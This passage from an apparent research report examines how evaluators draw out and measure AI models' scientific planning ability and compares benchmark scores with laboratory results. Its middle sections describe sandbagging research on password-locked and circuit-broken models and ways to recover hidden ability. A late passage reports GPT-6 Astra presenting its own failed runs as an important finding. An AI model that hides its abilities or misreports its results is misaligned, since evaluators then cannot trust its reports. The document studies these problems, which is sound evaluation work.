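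Training on a few examples can help show whether the model is learning the subject or already knew it. If 50 plans produce most of the gain from 5,000, the model probably already knew the biology and learned what kind of answer to give, since 50 plans can't contain much biology. However, a few examples can still teach the model a simple rule it didn't know. Needing many examples also doesn't prove that the model lacked the ability. Reinforcement learning may need thousands of attempts to bring out an existing ability, because a score doesn't show which sentence earned it.

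The Meta study's main results come from training sets of thousands of goals, so they can't show that a few would suffice. Wang and colleagues varied the amount of data from 500 to 15,000 examples. Qwen3-4B's scores for methods and experimental design kept rising as the data increased, ending about 3 points above the untrained model on each. This is weak evidence that training taught the model new skills, since larger training sets may also have meant more rounds of training.

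Evaluators can also check whether the gain carries over to fields outside the training data. Meta's medical training raised the score on economics goals from 26.0% to 32.4% and on physics goals from 26.4% to 32.6%. The model must have learned something more general than medical facts. This could be a new general skill, or just how to satisfy the seven guidelines, which were the same in every field. The larger gain on medical goals suggests that part of the improvement was specific to medicine.

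The most direct test is to draw many plans from the untrained model and see whether some are as good as the trained model's. If they are, training mainly made good plans more frequent. In an invented example, suppose 5% of the untrained model's plans reach the trained model's usual standard. The chance of finding at least one among 50 is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

If only one plan in 10,000 is that good, the chance is 0.5%. Failing to find a good plan therefore doesn't show that the model can't write one. Finding one isn't conclusive until a second grading confirms its score. The evaluator should also compare the trained and untrained models at several values of k. If the untrained model's best-of-k score catches up with the trained model's as k grows, training probably added little to what the model could already do.

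Goel and colleagues compare single plans and average scores, which doesn't settle this question, but their gain is small enough for the idea to be plausible. The rubrics have ten items, so one more satisfied item adds 10 points. If the original model's plans for the same goal had a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two plans would score about 5.6 points above the average, which is nearly all of the 5.8-point gain. On Idea2Plan, the best of three plans scored 5.9 points above the average for GPT-4.1 and 4.9 points above it for GPT-5, both with a worked example. Idea2Plan's models and rubrics are different, so the comparison is rough.

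In the Meta study, Goel and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with only the general guidelines in its reward, leaving out the criteria taken from each paper. Its score rose from 12.0% to 20.9%, half of the improvement it made when the reward included both. Advice to be specific and justify one's choices contains no scientific knowledge, so this half of the gain probably came mostly from a change in the model's habits. The paper-specific criteria may have taught the model something about experiments, or just given it more precise feedback.

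Overall, the Meta gain seems to come more from drawing out ability the model already had than from teaching it something new, though the evidence isn't decisive. Thoth is harder to judge. Sun and colleagues asked models to outline a protocol as a list of structured steps before writing it out. This raised the wording scores of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 Chat by about 3 to 4 points but didn't help the untrained Qwen3-8B. They attribute the lack of improvement to missing knowledge of protocols, though a small model might also struggle with the format itself. When they skipped the initial stage of training on protocol texts, the final model scored only 1.4 points lower on average, so that stage can't have supplied much of what the model needed.

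### What outside evaluators can do

Outside evaluators often can't run these experiments on the strongest models, because the developers keep the weights private. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders can often only send requests and read the outputs. They may also have little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, although the European Union's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

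Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model into three levels:

| Level | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning or a version without refusals |
| Grey-box | Also fine-tune on their own data and see the probabilities the model gives to possible next words |
| White-box | Also see and change the model's internal states, and fine-tune with their own training objective |

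They argue that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do, because results from prompts alone depend heavily on which prompts the evaluator tries. Ordinary grey-box access may not be enough for scientific plans. It would allow supervised fine-tuning on pairs of goals and plans, but this method did little or made plans worse in the studies of research plans. Meta's method needs a reward and a different training objective, which would probably require white-box access or a special service from the developer.

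Commercial fine-tuning services partly substitute for access to a model's weights. Huang and colleagues used one to train GPT-4.1, whose weights are private. But a developer may offer only certain training methods or filter the training data, and a safety evaluator may need to train on the material the filter blocks.

Developers have reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a leaked dataset for removing the model's safeguards would help people misuse it. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and software that keeps the weights on the developer's own servers. Some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use at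 this scale.

For planning tests, it might work for the evaluator to supply the goals, rubrics and reward, and for the developer to run the training and return the plans. The evaluator would never handle the weights, but would have to trust the developer to train the model properly.

Without such an arrangement, outsiders can train open models such as GLM 5.2 on other protocols and measure the gain on BenchBench-Protocol. But the result would be weak evidence about Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, because models respond very differently to the same training. With Meta's method, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.9% to 18.5% on the machine-learning goals, while Gemma-3-4B rose from 12.0% to 16.7%.

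## Testing elicitation methods on models with a known hidden ability

An evaluator may try better prompts, a new scaffold, many samples and some fine-tuning, and find that the model's plans barely improve. Either the model can't plan any better, or the methods were too weak to show that it can. METR suggests having a second team try, which helps a little, but two teams using the same methods can miss the same ability.

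How much a failed search means depends on how often the methods would have found an ability that was there. Say the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the model has a large untapped ability and that it has none. If the methods would find such an ability nine times in ten, and never report one that doesn't exist, then after a failed search

chance that the ability exists = (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 9%

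If the methods would find the ability only four times in ten, the chance is still 38%. With an ordinary model, nobody can work out how often the methods succeed, because nobody knows what the model can really do.

### Locked models and the share recovered

The remedy is to build a model whose full ability is known. A password-locked model does a task well when a certain phrase is in the prompt and badly when it isn't. Its builders measure both scores, and then they or another team apply an elicitation method without the password. The result is

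share recovered = (elicited score − locked score) ÷ (unlocked score − locked score)

A locked model might score 30% on a set of planning tasks without the password and 70% with it. If a new scaffold raises the score without the password to 60%, it recovers (60 − 30) ÷ (70 − 30), or 75%, of the gap between the two original scores. The evaluator knows the model can score 70%, so the scaffold has missed at least 10 points. The same gain is 43% of the distance from 30% to a perfect score, but the model may not be capable of a perfect score.

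*Password-locked models*, a forum post about work at the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes one purpose as testing evaluations on models that "aren't trying". Much of this research comes from a concern that a model might underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. But the share of the hidden ability that an elicitation method recovers is also useful for judging how thorough the method is.

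### What a few demonstrations can recover

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) were the first to test elicitation this way at length, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a prompt is unreasonable if it effectively supplies the ability. For translating single French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French dictionary in the prompt isn't. Deciding which prompts are reasonable is the same problem as choosing E, the set of setups an evaluator allows.

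They locked small models on five tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, explaining why code is wrong, and a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the models on correct answers from another source, such as GPT-4.

On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Recovering it on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full written solution contains more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorise. Training on one area of mathematics also recovered performance in the others, often even when each area had its own password, although the results on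 MMLU varied by subject.

Recovery was sometimes incomplete. On code critiques, training on reference critiques never brought the model up to its unlocked score, however many were used, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well. Training on critiques from the strong model used to build the lock nearly closed the gap. Demonstrations from a weak model, Llama 7B, also left a gap on most tasks regardless of their number, although the locked models still outperformed Llama 7B itself.

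Reinforcement learning fell short when the locked model started from too low a level. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This method recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and critiques, but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to learn from.

Some of the successes may have come easily because the locks were weak. On two of the four main tasks, even training on a few poor answers raised the score slightly, which shouldn't happen with a sound lock, though the effect was too small to explain the main results. In the toy task, models that learned the lock from the start of training could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that learned it later.

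### Prompts, steering and fine-tuning

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and steering in *The Elicitation Game*. Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, but not its weights. The researchers tested these methods on ordinary password-locked models and on "circuit-broken" ones, which had further training to make the hidden ability harder to recover.

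According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering failed. On coding, only fine-tuning worked, so they recommended fine-tuning.

Le and colleagues then showed that steering had failed partly because of the method used. Steering usually adds a fixed amount to the activations along some direction. They instead set the activations along that direction to the value they have when the model is unlocked. In one small model, this value was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 60% of the way from locked to unlocked, then rose sharply. Adding too little to reach that point would recover almost none of the hidden ability,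 and an evaluator might conclude that the model had none.

Across eleven password-locked models, this method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on school science questions. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%, and adding random noise to the weights recovered at most 3%. On three of the models from *The Elicitation Game*, the new method recovered 94%, 99% and 44%.

However, the method takes its target values from the unlocked model's activations, usually obtained with the password, which an evaluator of an ordinary model doesn't have. On questions about hazardous knowledge, a version that used no password recovered only about 28%. The 94% to 101% result therefore shows that steering can work when activations from the unlocked model are available, but it isn't fairly comparable with results from prompts or fine-tuning, which don't need those activations.

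The results on circuit-broken models were much worse. On models that Le and colleagues built themselves, the new method scored −11%, leaving the model slightly worse than before, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. On a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, the method seemed to recover 89% when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. But when the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the method recovered 35% in coherent answers, which are what someone testing laboratory plans would need.

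Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, found a similar divide. Changing the activations at one layer succeeded in 28 of 33 runs on ordinary locks, with a median recovery of 96%, but failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models. Replaying the activations that the password had produced recovered the full ability of those models, but this method also needs the password.

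### When fine-tuning does badly

Fine-tuning looks less dependable in a newer comparison. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried several methods on Mistral versions of both kinds of locked model from *The Elicitation Game*. Their own method finds attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words, that seem to be involved in the lock, and trains only those. The scores are accuracies rather than shares recovered:

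| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Starting the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
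| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the password-locked models, putting five examples in the prompt worked better than every form of training, except that training selected heads did slightly better in one model. An evaluator who followed the usual advice and relied on ordinary fine-tuning would have missed much of what these models could do.

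The choice of training examples may explain part of this. Niyigaba and colleagues took theirs from MMLU, while Le and colleagues tested the same family of locked models on questions about hazardous knowledge. If the locks mainly cover the hazardous questions, examples from MMLU may not have been close enough to undo them. But in the 2024 study, training on one part of MMLU often helped with the others, so this can't be the full explanation.

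Fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs. Training all the weights of the password-locked base model gave an average of 28.2% over five runs, with a spread of about 17 points either way. A low score from a single run is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

Prompts can't replace training, though. On the circuit-broken base model, starting the answer for the model gave 60.8% and prompting with five examples gave 26.8%, but neither method worked well on the instruct version. An evaluator couldn't have predicted from the models which prompt to use.

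### When training recovers more than the password

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test run by the UK AI Security Institute and two partners. One team prepared five models, two of them password-locked, and another team had to identify the locked ones without the passwords.

Prompting was unreliable. The testers tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, some of which, such as Bible verses, they didn't expect to help an ordinary model. One locked model gained less from the prompts than two ordinary models did. Training on a single correct demonstration worked much better, bringing both locked models up to at least their unlocked performance on the tasks where they had hidden their ability. The team ran some of these tests only after the game ended.

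On a set of cybersecurity exercises, one demonstration raised a locked model's accuracy by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The share recovered is 35 ÷ 13, or about 270%. The password may not have brought out everything the model could do, or the demonstration may have taught it something. Some of the gain may also be due to luck, because the testers kept the training checkpoint that scored highest on the evaluation.

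Ordinary models improved too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, which is an elicitation gap in a model that nobody had locked. On noughts and crosses, most models' scores rose to nearly 100%, but the training had supplied the answer, because their opponent always played the same way and they could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much a model takes from its training data, which might help to distinguish such teaching from elicitation.

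Demonstrations of other tasks added almost nothing for the model that hid its ability only on the cybersecurity exercises. A demonstration of a science question did add 17 points on those exercises when the model hid its ability on many tasks. An evaluator who can't produce a good example of the task itself could therefore easily miss an ability that is hidden only on that task.

### Would this work for scientific plans?

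As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on long scientific plans. Taylor and colleagues used tasks with clear correct answers, and Le and colleagues list open-ended writing as untested. The high recovery rates on school science questions and short programs may not apply to a 30-step protocol.

The main difficulty is finding good demonstrations, and supervised fine-tuning on example plans has sometimes made plans worse. Taylor and colleagues think ideal demonstrations may be impossible to produce for research tasks, and suggest reinforcement learning if a grader can judge the results reliably. But the 2024 experiments show that reinforcement learning can fail when the model performs too poorly at the start. Of the tasks in those experiments, code critiques are probably the most like planning, since the model has to write an explanation and many wordings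 are acceptable. Good demonstrations fell short on that task.

A hidden ability may be easier to recover than one that nobody has drawn out. A locked model has already learned to do the task well under one condition, so a method may only have to reproduce the effect of that condition. An ordinary model given the coverslip task might forget the washing, overlook the microscope and choose the wrong plate for three unrelated reasons, so fixing one mistake would leave the others. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly say that an ordinary model may produce good answers less readily than one that has practised them, so their results are less informative about failures that nobody intended.

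Eliciting a hidden ability can also be harder in a locked model than in an ordinary one. Circuit-broken models are designed to resist elicitation, whereas an ordinary model may need only a reminder, as GPT-4.1 did for resources and ethics on Idea2Plan. A method that fails on a circuit-broken model could still work well on GPT-4.1, so recovery rates from locked models can't serve as estimates for ordinary ones. They are more useful for ruling methods out. If a method can't recover much from a simple lock on planning tasks, its failure to improve an ordinary model's plans is very weak evidence that the model can't plan better.

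Locked models are also a poor test of tools as an elicitation method. A search engine can give a model facts it never had, so a locked model with a search engine could outscore the unlocked model without one, even if the search did nothing to bring out the hidden ability. The evaluator would need to measure the locked and unlocked scores with the same tools.

A planning version of the test would need a large difference between those two scores. If a team locked Meta's trained version of Qwen3-30B so that it fell back to its original level on machine-learning goals, the difference would be only 5.8 points, and a 3-point error in the elicited score would change the share recovered by 52 percentage points. Qwen3-4B would be a better candidate. It gained 17.7 points from training, so the same error would change the share by 17 percentage points. In the multiple-choice tests by Le and colleagues,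 the difference was between 77 and 98 points, so the same error would change the share by at most 4 percentage points.

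## Comparing benchmark scores with work done in laboratories

Suppose an evaluator has found the best setup, checked the grader and confirmed the gain on new tasks. The model then writes a plan for staining cells in a 96-well plate, and the plan earns full marks before anyone has tried it in a laboratory.

Three quantities are easy to confuse. Elicited performance is the quality of the plan a model can write in the best setup the evaluator allows. User performance is the quality of the plan a typical user gets from the same model. Bench success is how often the work succeeds when someone carries it out. In the coverslip example, a skilled evaluator might get a plan that covers the volumes, the washing and the microscope check, while a student who asks one question might get a plan without the check. Someone with the full plan could still lose most of the cells by squirting the washing liquid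 straight onto them.

A benchmark score comes from plans written in one setup, so it can be lower than elicited performance. It can also be much higher than bench success, partly because rubrics give partial credit and experiments often don't. Say a protocol has ten critical steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. A rubric with one criterion per step would give an average score of 90%. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that a plan has all ten steps right is

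0.9¹⁰ = 35%

If someone following a correct plan succeeds half the time, and a plan with a wrong step always fails, about 17% of laboratory attempts succeed.

### Protocols that worked in the laboratory

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has some of the best evidence that model-written protocols can work. AISI graded protocols for three biology tasks on the 10-point scale from its Long-Form Tasks and saw the first feasible ones in late 2024. Laboratory tests then showed that selected protocols were feasible in practice.

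This is good evidence that the high scores weren't just a reward for convincing nonsense, but it isn't a success rate. AISI's discussion of the result doesn't cover how many protocols the laboratory tried, how AISI selected them or how skilled the people carrying them out were. If the laboratory had tried five and all five had worked, the true success rate could still be as low as

0.05^(1/5) = 55%

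at the usual 95% level of confidence. An experienced technician may also fill in a vague step without noticing, so a protocol that works for the technician could fail for a beginner.

AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for a virology task, some with leading models and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the gain in percentage points depends on how well the internet-only group did. A success rate of 10% in that group would imply about 34% with a model, and a rate of 40% would imply about 76%.

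These participants wrote their own prompts, so the result doesn't depend on a skilled evaluator, but it still covers only written protocols. The only evidence AISI reports on success in the laboratory is that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard tasks when they had a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The people who used it more may also have been more motivated, so this doesn't show that the extra use helped.

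AISI warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give, even though the best models do well on its other written tests. On questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, they scored almost 90% higher than experts, who averaged 44%.

### What GPT-5's 79-fold improvement measures

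OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 could learn from the results of its own plans. The task was to improve a protocol for cloning, in which scientists join a piece of DNA to a plasmid and get bacteria to take up and copy the plasmid. In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 versions of the joining reaction. Scientists ran them, and GPT-5 saw the best results before the next round. In a separate single round, it proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria.

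The best combination produced 79 times as many correct clones as the standard protocol from the same amount of DNA. This figure measures yield, not the speed of cloning or GPT-5's effect on the scientists' productivity.

Most of the gain came from simply spinning the bacteria down and removing half the liquid before adding the DNA, which improved the yield 36-fold. Other researchers had already reported a similar method that concentrates the cells at an earlier stage. The new joining reaction, which used two added proteins in a combination that OpenAI considers new to laboratory methods, improved the yield 2.6-fold. OpenAI doesn't expect it to replace the standard reaction for most uses, because the standard one is simpler and more robust.

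Selection error was a risk here, as it is when an evaluator picks the best of many prompts. The scientists measured each of the 44 joining reactions only once in the first screen, so some of the best results were probably due to luck. When they retested the top eight, many of the gains shrank. The 79-fold figure is more reliable because it comes from three independent repeats of the winning combination.

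OpenAI says people carried out the protocols and uploaded the data, using fixed prompts and giving no guidance beyond clarifying questions. That is a fair description of the rounds themselves, so the ideas were probably GPT-5's. But people had already helped by choosing a problem with one clear number to improve and results within a day or two. They had also dropped the usual requirement that the joining reaction happen in one step at one temperature, and postponed proposals that needed ingredients the laboratory didn't have to hand. Many research problems have none of these advantages.

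The test also had no comparison group. A biologist or a simple optimisation program given the same 57 trials might have found a large improvement too, especially since concentrating the cells helped so much. The result shows that GPT-5's plans could improve a real experiment, but not that they were better than the alternatives.

OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5 shows how a written test could understate a model's ability. Scientists generally avoid spinning and resuspending the bacteria used because they consider them fragile. A grader using a rubric based on standard practice might therefore have marked down this step, even though it was the change that worked best. GPT-5 could probably have done better in another setup. OpenAI writes that its fixed prompt kept the model looking for new ideas when it could have refined good ones, and expects a better balance to bring larger gains.

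OpenAI and its partners also had a robot carry out both the standard protocol and one of GPT-5's early protocols. The new protocol did 2.39 times as well as the standard one when people did the work and 2.13 times as well when the robot did. But with either protocol, the robot got only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did. The better plan kept most of its relative advantage when it was carried out less skillfully, but a laboratory that needed a certain number of colonies could still have failed with it.

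### A randomised trial with 153 novices

Much less of the models' ability seems to carry over to laboratory work when the user is a beginner. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group, of 77, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 people could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

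The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks: pipetting, growing human cells, cloning, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The instructions gave only the goal of each task. Participants had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

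The main outcome, registered in advance, was finishing the three core tasks of cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four people with models and five without finished all three. In the table, the risk ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without, so a ratio above 1 means that people with models succeeded more often. The percentages for four of the single tasks are calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues report.

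| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

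None of these differences is statistically significant. But the trial had so few completions that, going by the interval for the core tasks, access to models could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had expected 27% and 12%. At the observed rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

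Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with language models reached the cell-culture goal about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models had completed 21 of them. Using a statistical analysis of all the tasks combined, which they chose after seeing the results, they estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell-culture difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because it excludes people who dropped out and is one of several made without correcting for multiple tests.

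The trial's results still differ greatly from AISI's results for written protocols. AISI's interval for the improvement in odds starts at 2.8, about where the trial's interval for finishing the core tasks ends. The two studies used different tasks and people, so we can't tell from them exactly how much smaller the improvement is in the laboratory than on paper. But given these results, it is risky to assume that a person who can write a much better protocol with a model will be much more likely to finish the experiment.

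### How much weak elicitation explains

Hong and colleagues suggest that participants may not have drawn out everything the models could do. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person. AISI found that by mid-2025, models could beat experts at answering novices' questions about photographs from the laboratory, but 40% of participants never uploaded an image and so got none of that help.

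Beginners also have trouble recognising a bad answer or knowing what to ask next. An evaluator who reads transcripts would notice that a model had assumed the wrong cell type, but a beginner might follow its advice for a week. Between the second and eighth weeks, belief in the models' usefulness fell among people who had access to the models and rose among those who didn't.

If weak elicitation were the main problem, though, people who used the models more should probably have done better. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check, neither the number of tokens nor the number of images predicted success. This evidence has the same weakness as AISI's opposite finding, because participants chose how much to use the models. Someone whose cells kept dying, for example, might have asked more questions. The interval for tokens is also wide enough to include a useful benefit.

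The cloning results are stronger evidence that the models themselves were part of the problem. People with models asked for materials sooner, but were no quicker to ask for the correct ones, because the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and ingredients. Better prompts might have prevented some of these errors, but AISI found that models of that period struggled to design a complete plasmid even with web search and specialist software. The best model of October 2026 still failed most of its protocol attempts on BenchBench-Cloning, although that test is probably harder.

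Cloning also limited the main result. Only 12 people with models and 14 without completed the cloning task, so no more than that in each group could have finished the core set, however much the models helped with the other tasks.

Some of what participants lacked may be hard to learn from any written answer. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone open a flask without contaminating it may teach more than reading about it, since even a perfect written plan doesn't give the reader manual skill.

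Weak elicitation therefore probably explains part of the trial's result, but not most of it. This applies to mid-2025 models and people with four hours of training. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and people have had another year to learn how to use language models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial's setup supports this warning, because the worst case is more likely to involve a trained biologist with good tools than an undergraduate working alone.

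The setup also made the work easier in some ways than it would be outside the study. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy anything. The cloning task was simpler than most real ones, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project.

### Good scores and unusable research

Laboratory trials are slow, so there is more evidence from research done on computers. This evidence shows that a model can score well and still produce work that nobody would accept, but it can't show what happens to cells.

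Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. In November 2026, Hong of Epoch AI (not the Hong who led the novice trial) reported how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models did on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. All six, including the two at the top of the index, fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

An index of this kind averages over many skills, so a model can score well overall and still be weak at one that a particular job requires. A research team choosing between models would probably learn more from trying them on a few of its own tasks.

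In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe an earlier round of the same project, which scored models by the share of items their work satisfied on a rubric for human employees. A score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, each averaging 65%, but a manager would still have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for changes. The models may simply have satisfied the easier items, because they were good at suggesting research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

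When GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models, it set their token limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The experimental plan may have looked fine, but the mistake became visible only in the results.

Epoch AI's average can also understate how much of the work models can do. Hong, Burnham and Bye removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If evaluators remove each task once models can do it, the average covers only the work that is still difficult.

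A larger study found that research can look better when it is read than when its code is run. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that 936 AI agents spent 12 weeks producing a study each, mostly about AI itself. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' papers scored higher on experimental rigour and clarity. But running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. A model that grades a laboratory protocol also reads only text, and it has no code to run.

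Results also fall short when the target is a measured improvement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This early version of the test covers only one human method, and the agents might do better against another. GPT-5's cloning experiments show that a model can do well when the target is narrow and the feedback is quick.

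### Measuring the three quantities separately

The novice trial changed only whether people had access to a model. A different trial could give everyone the same model and change who gets the plan from it and who carries the plan out. The bench success rates below are invented:

| Who gets the plan from the model | Novice carries it out | Technician carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 30% |
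| Skilled evaluator | 7% | 60% |

In this example, better elicitation raises bench success by 30 points when a technician does the work and by 2 points when a novice does. The elicitation gap exists in both columns, but the novice's mistakes at the bench hide most of it. A safety evaluator who looked only at the novice results would conclude that the model was nearly harmless, while one who looked only at the evaluator's plans and the technician's results would greatly overestimate what a beginner could do alone. Tests related to dangerous work could use harmless stand-in tasks, as the novice trial did.

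The column for technicians would also be much cheaper to measure. For a 90% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, with the same one-sided 5% test that Hong and colleagues used, each group needs about

8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people or plans. Detecting a rise from 30% to 60% takes about 43 plans per group. For novices, even a doubling from the 6.6% in the trial's internet group to 13.2% would take nearly 350 people per group, more than four times as many as the trial had.

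A benchmark developer with a smaller budget could test 20 or 30 plans in the laboratory, chosen at random from the full range of scores. If high-scoring plans worked no more often than low-scoring ones, a better prompt that raised the benchmark score would give little reason to expect better experiments. If high-scoring plans worked much more often, the developer could estimate how many benchmark points correspond to a given rise in the laboratory success rate, at least for a technician of similar skill. Some low-scoring plans may work, as GPT-5's rough handling of the bacteria did.
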